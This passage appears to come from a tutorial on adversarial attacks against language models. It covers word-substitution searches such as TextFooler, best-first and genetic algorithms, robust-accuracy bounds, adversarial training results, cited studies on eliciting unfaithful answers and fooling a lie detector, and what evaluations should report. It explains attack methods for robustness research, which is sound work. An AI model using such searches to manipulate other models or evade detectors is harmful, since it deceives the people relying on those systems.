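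Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reword questions to make a model give answers that the supplied text does not support. Their token-by-token searches use a lightweight similarity filter, because a strict check on thousands of candidates would be impractical. A language model then judges whether the original and reworded questions imply each other, and only questions that pass count as successes. Across ten models and three datasets, the largest fall in faithfulness to the text was 50%, for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Because the judge is also a language model, it may miss the same changes of meaning as the model under attack.

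*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) used human ratings to filter rewrites before scoring them. People and a language model rewrote statements to fool a lie detector, and 349 other people rated whether the rewrites fitted a summary of the original. The researchers then dropped the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, 24% of the total, but none of the model's. A language model may therefore be a better source of edits than a synonym list, at least for whole-sentence rewrites.

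### Adding nonsense to the passage

Tests like AddAny can still reveal errors. AddAny's strings make a passage less natural but leave the sentence with the answer in place, so a model that switches from "Prague" to "Gospić" is wrong as long as a reader would still answer "Prague".

Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument for one of their attacks, which adds at most three tokens after the unchanged question. They count the result as equivalent to the original because the added tokens contain no new task or assumption. They also warn against strictly comparing this attack with those that reword the question.

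The added words still need checking, because a reader could take "Tesla moved city Vienna 1880" as a claim that contradicts the passage, and "Prague" would then no longer be the only defensible answer. Even a valid error of this kind shows only that added words can distract the model, and is little evidence of how it handles ordinary rewording. Natural-looking text matters more when the attack also has to get past a human reader, as with fake news or spam.

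### When a search finds nothing

A model is robust on a question if it gives the correct answer for every allowed version of the text. Its robust accuracy is the share of questions for which this holds:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x') = y_j \text{ for every } x' \in S(x_j)\big],$$

where $S(x_j)$ is the set of allowed versions of text $x_j$, including the original, and $y_j$ is the correct answer. A search tests only some of these versions, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on $R$. A better search can only lower it.

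For short texts, a program can test every allowed version and count exactly how many cause an error. The SST-2 sentences in Ivgi and Berant's experiments had 28 allowed versions on average, but a BoolQ passage had about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is too many to test. If 300 versions of the passage drawn at random all leave the answer unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the allowed versions cause an error, though 1% is still 3.6 × 10²³ texts.

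A guided search can miss existing errors for several reasons. On a plateau, which can come from exact match or from rounded probabilities, the scores give it no basis for choosing between edits. With a small query budget, it may stop while the loss is still rising. A greedy search's early choices can also rule out the combination of edits that works. And if the synonym list contains no harmful substitute, no search of that list can find one. The record of the search helps to separate these cases. If every candidate had the same score, the search gave no information about which edits weaken the model. If the loss rose at every step until the queries ran out, a larger budget might well have found an error.

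### Going back to an earlier choice

Best-first search avoids some dead ends by keeping a list of the texts it has scored. It always edits the text for which the model gives the correct answer the lowest probability. When edits to that text stop helping, it returns to an earlier one.

If the answer to the Tesla question changes only when the probability of "Prague" falls below 0.35, greedy search gets stuck at 0.41. Best-first search goes back to the version with "relocate" (0.64), assuming that neither change to "city" alone scored lower. It then replaces "city" with "metropolis" in that version, which lowers the probability to 0.30, and finds the error.

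Like TextFooler, Ivgi and Berant's version, BFF, chooses a word before trying substitutes, but it ranks the words again after each change. On a BoolQ passage, choosing the word first cuts each step from about 139 queries to about 42.

Four searches used the same allowed edits, with at most 2,000 queries per text and at most about 10% of the words changed. The table gives the percentage of texts on which the model still answered correctly.

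| Dataset and model | No attack | Random sampling | TextFooler | Genetic | Best-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, RoBERTa-large | 84.5 | 62.1 | 67.7 | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| IMDB, BERT-base | 93.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 | 54.1 | 49.9 |

On BoolQ, the same model looks 67.7% robust under TextFooler and 50.2% robust under best-first search (BFF). Random sampling also found more errors than TextFooler did. A larger search budget would not have helped TextFooler, because it visits each word once and then stops. BFF and the genetic algorithm kept finding errors as Ivgi and Berant raised the budget.

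BFF also updates its ranking, so backtracking accounts for only part of its gain. When Ivgi and Berant removed only the backtracking, success fell, especially on BoolQ. Greedy search fared better in a comparison by Morris and colleagues, who gave a genetic algorithm the same edits as TextFooler's greedy search. The genetic algorithm raised success on film reviews only from 91.1% to 95.0% with the original filters and from 10.6% to 12.0% with the strict ones, and it used more than 40 times as many queries. Dead ends probably matter more when a text has many possible edits but the search is allowed to make only a few.

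BFF apparently missed errors too, since adding TextFooler lowered the share of reviews that the IMDB model still got right from 49.9% to 41.2%. On SST-2, the two searches together lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 80.5%. There were so few allowed versions that neither search could have missed much.

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. The method computes an upper bound on the loss over every allowed edit, and if that bound is low enough, no allowed edit can change the answer. For a question-answering model that always answers, a bound below ln 2 would be enough. Ivgi and Berant wrote in 2021 that such bounds became too loose to be useful in transformers because the uncertainty grows from layer to layer. A certificate also covers only the allowed edits, such as swaps from a fixed synonym list.

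### Training on the errors a search finds

Researchers can add found errors to the training data with their correct labels. Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler's examples, and BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with five random seeds and found no significant change in robustness, whether they added 7,382 of TextFooler's examples or 825 from the strict version.

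Ivgi and Berant tested whether such training also protects a model against searches it was not trained against. They either added examples once, generated by attacking the finished model, or generated new ones throughout training as the model changed. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Training examples | BoolQ: TextFooler | BoolQ: best-first | BoolQ: genetic | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: best-first | IMDB: genetic |
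|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.7 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 70.2 | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| TextFooler, once | 75.0 | 61.5 | 63.4 | 77.5 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| TextFooler, throughout | 74.8 | 65.3 | 67.4 | 84.2 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| Best-first, once | 74.8 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 64.1 |
| Best-first, throughout | 76.1 | 69.0 | 70.3 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 81.9 |

Training helped against other searches too, as all of these models resisted the genetic algorithm better than the original model did, though none had trained on its examples. But on IMDB, adding TextFooler's examples a single time produced a gain of 7.3 points against TextFooler, compared with 2.6 against the other two searches. Retesting that model only with TextFooler would overstate its gain against other searches.

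Generating best-first examples throughout training worked best but made training 216 times slower on BoolQ and 271 times slower on IMDB. Adding 12 randomly altered copies of each training text required no search and took much less computation. It gave the IMDB model 60.1% accuracy under TextFooler and BFF combined, while adding best-first examples once gave 54.3%. Welbl and colleagues similarly found that random name swaps protected BERT better than swaps found by their search.

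Ivgi and Berant's searches all used the same synonym list, so their results give little evidence about new kinds of edit. A later study by Boreshban and colleagues (2023) was less encouraging: training on BERT-Attack's examples slightly raised TextFooler's success rate on SQuAD. The two attacks take their substitutes from different sources, so a fair retest after training should change both the search and the set of edits.

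### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge either a found error or a failed search. The last column gives them for the successful search on the Tesla question.

| Item | Details to give | Tesla search |
|---|---|---|
| Search score | The formula, and any rounding by the service | Probability of "Prague", unrounded |
| Success test | The exact condition for a wrong answer | The top answer names another city |
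| Allowed edits | The source of substitutes and every filter | Three words for "move", two for "city" |
| Tied candidates | How many shared the best score at each step, and the rule for choosing between them | No ties |
| Queries | The limit and the number used, including repeats | 10 used, no limit set |
| Restarts | How many, and what changed each time | None |
| Human validity check | The number of texts and readers, the question they answered, and their accuracy on unaltered texts | Not yet done |

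Results should include the success rate both before and after invalid edits are removed, because the difference can be large, as it was for synonym substitution in JevAdvBench. The rate after removal may be too low, since a search that stops at an invalid edit never tries later edits. Rerunning the search with that edit blocked would show whether there was still a valid error to find.
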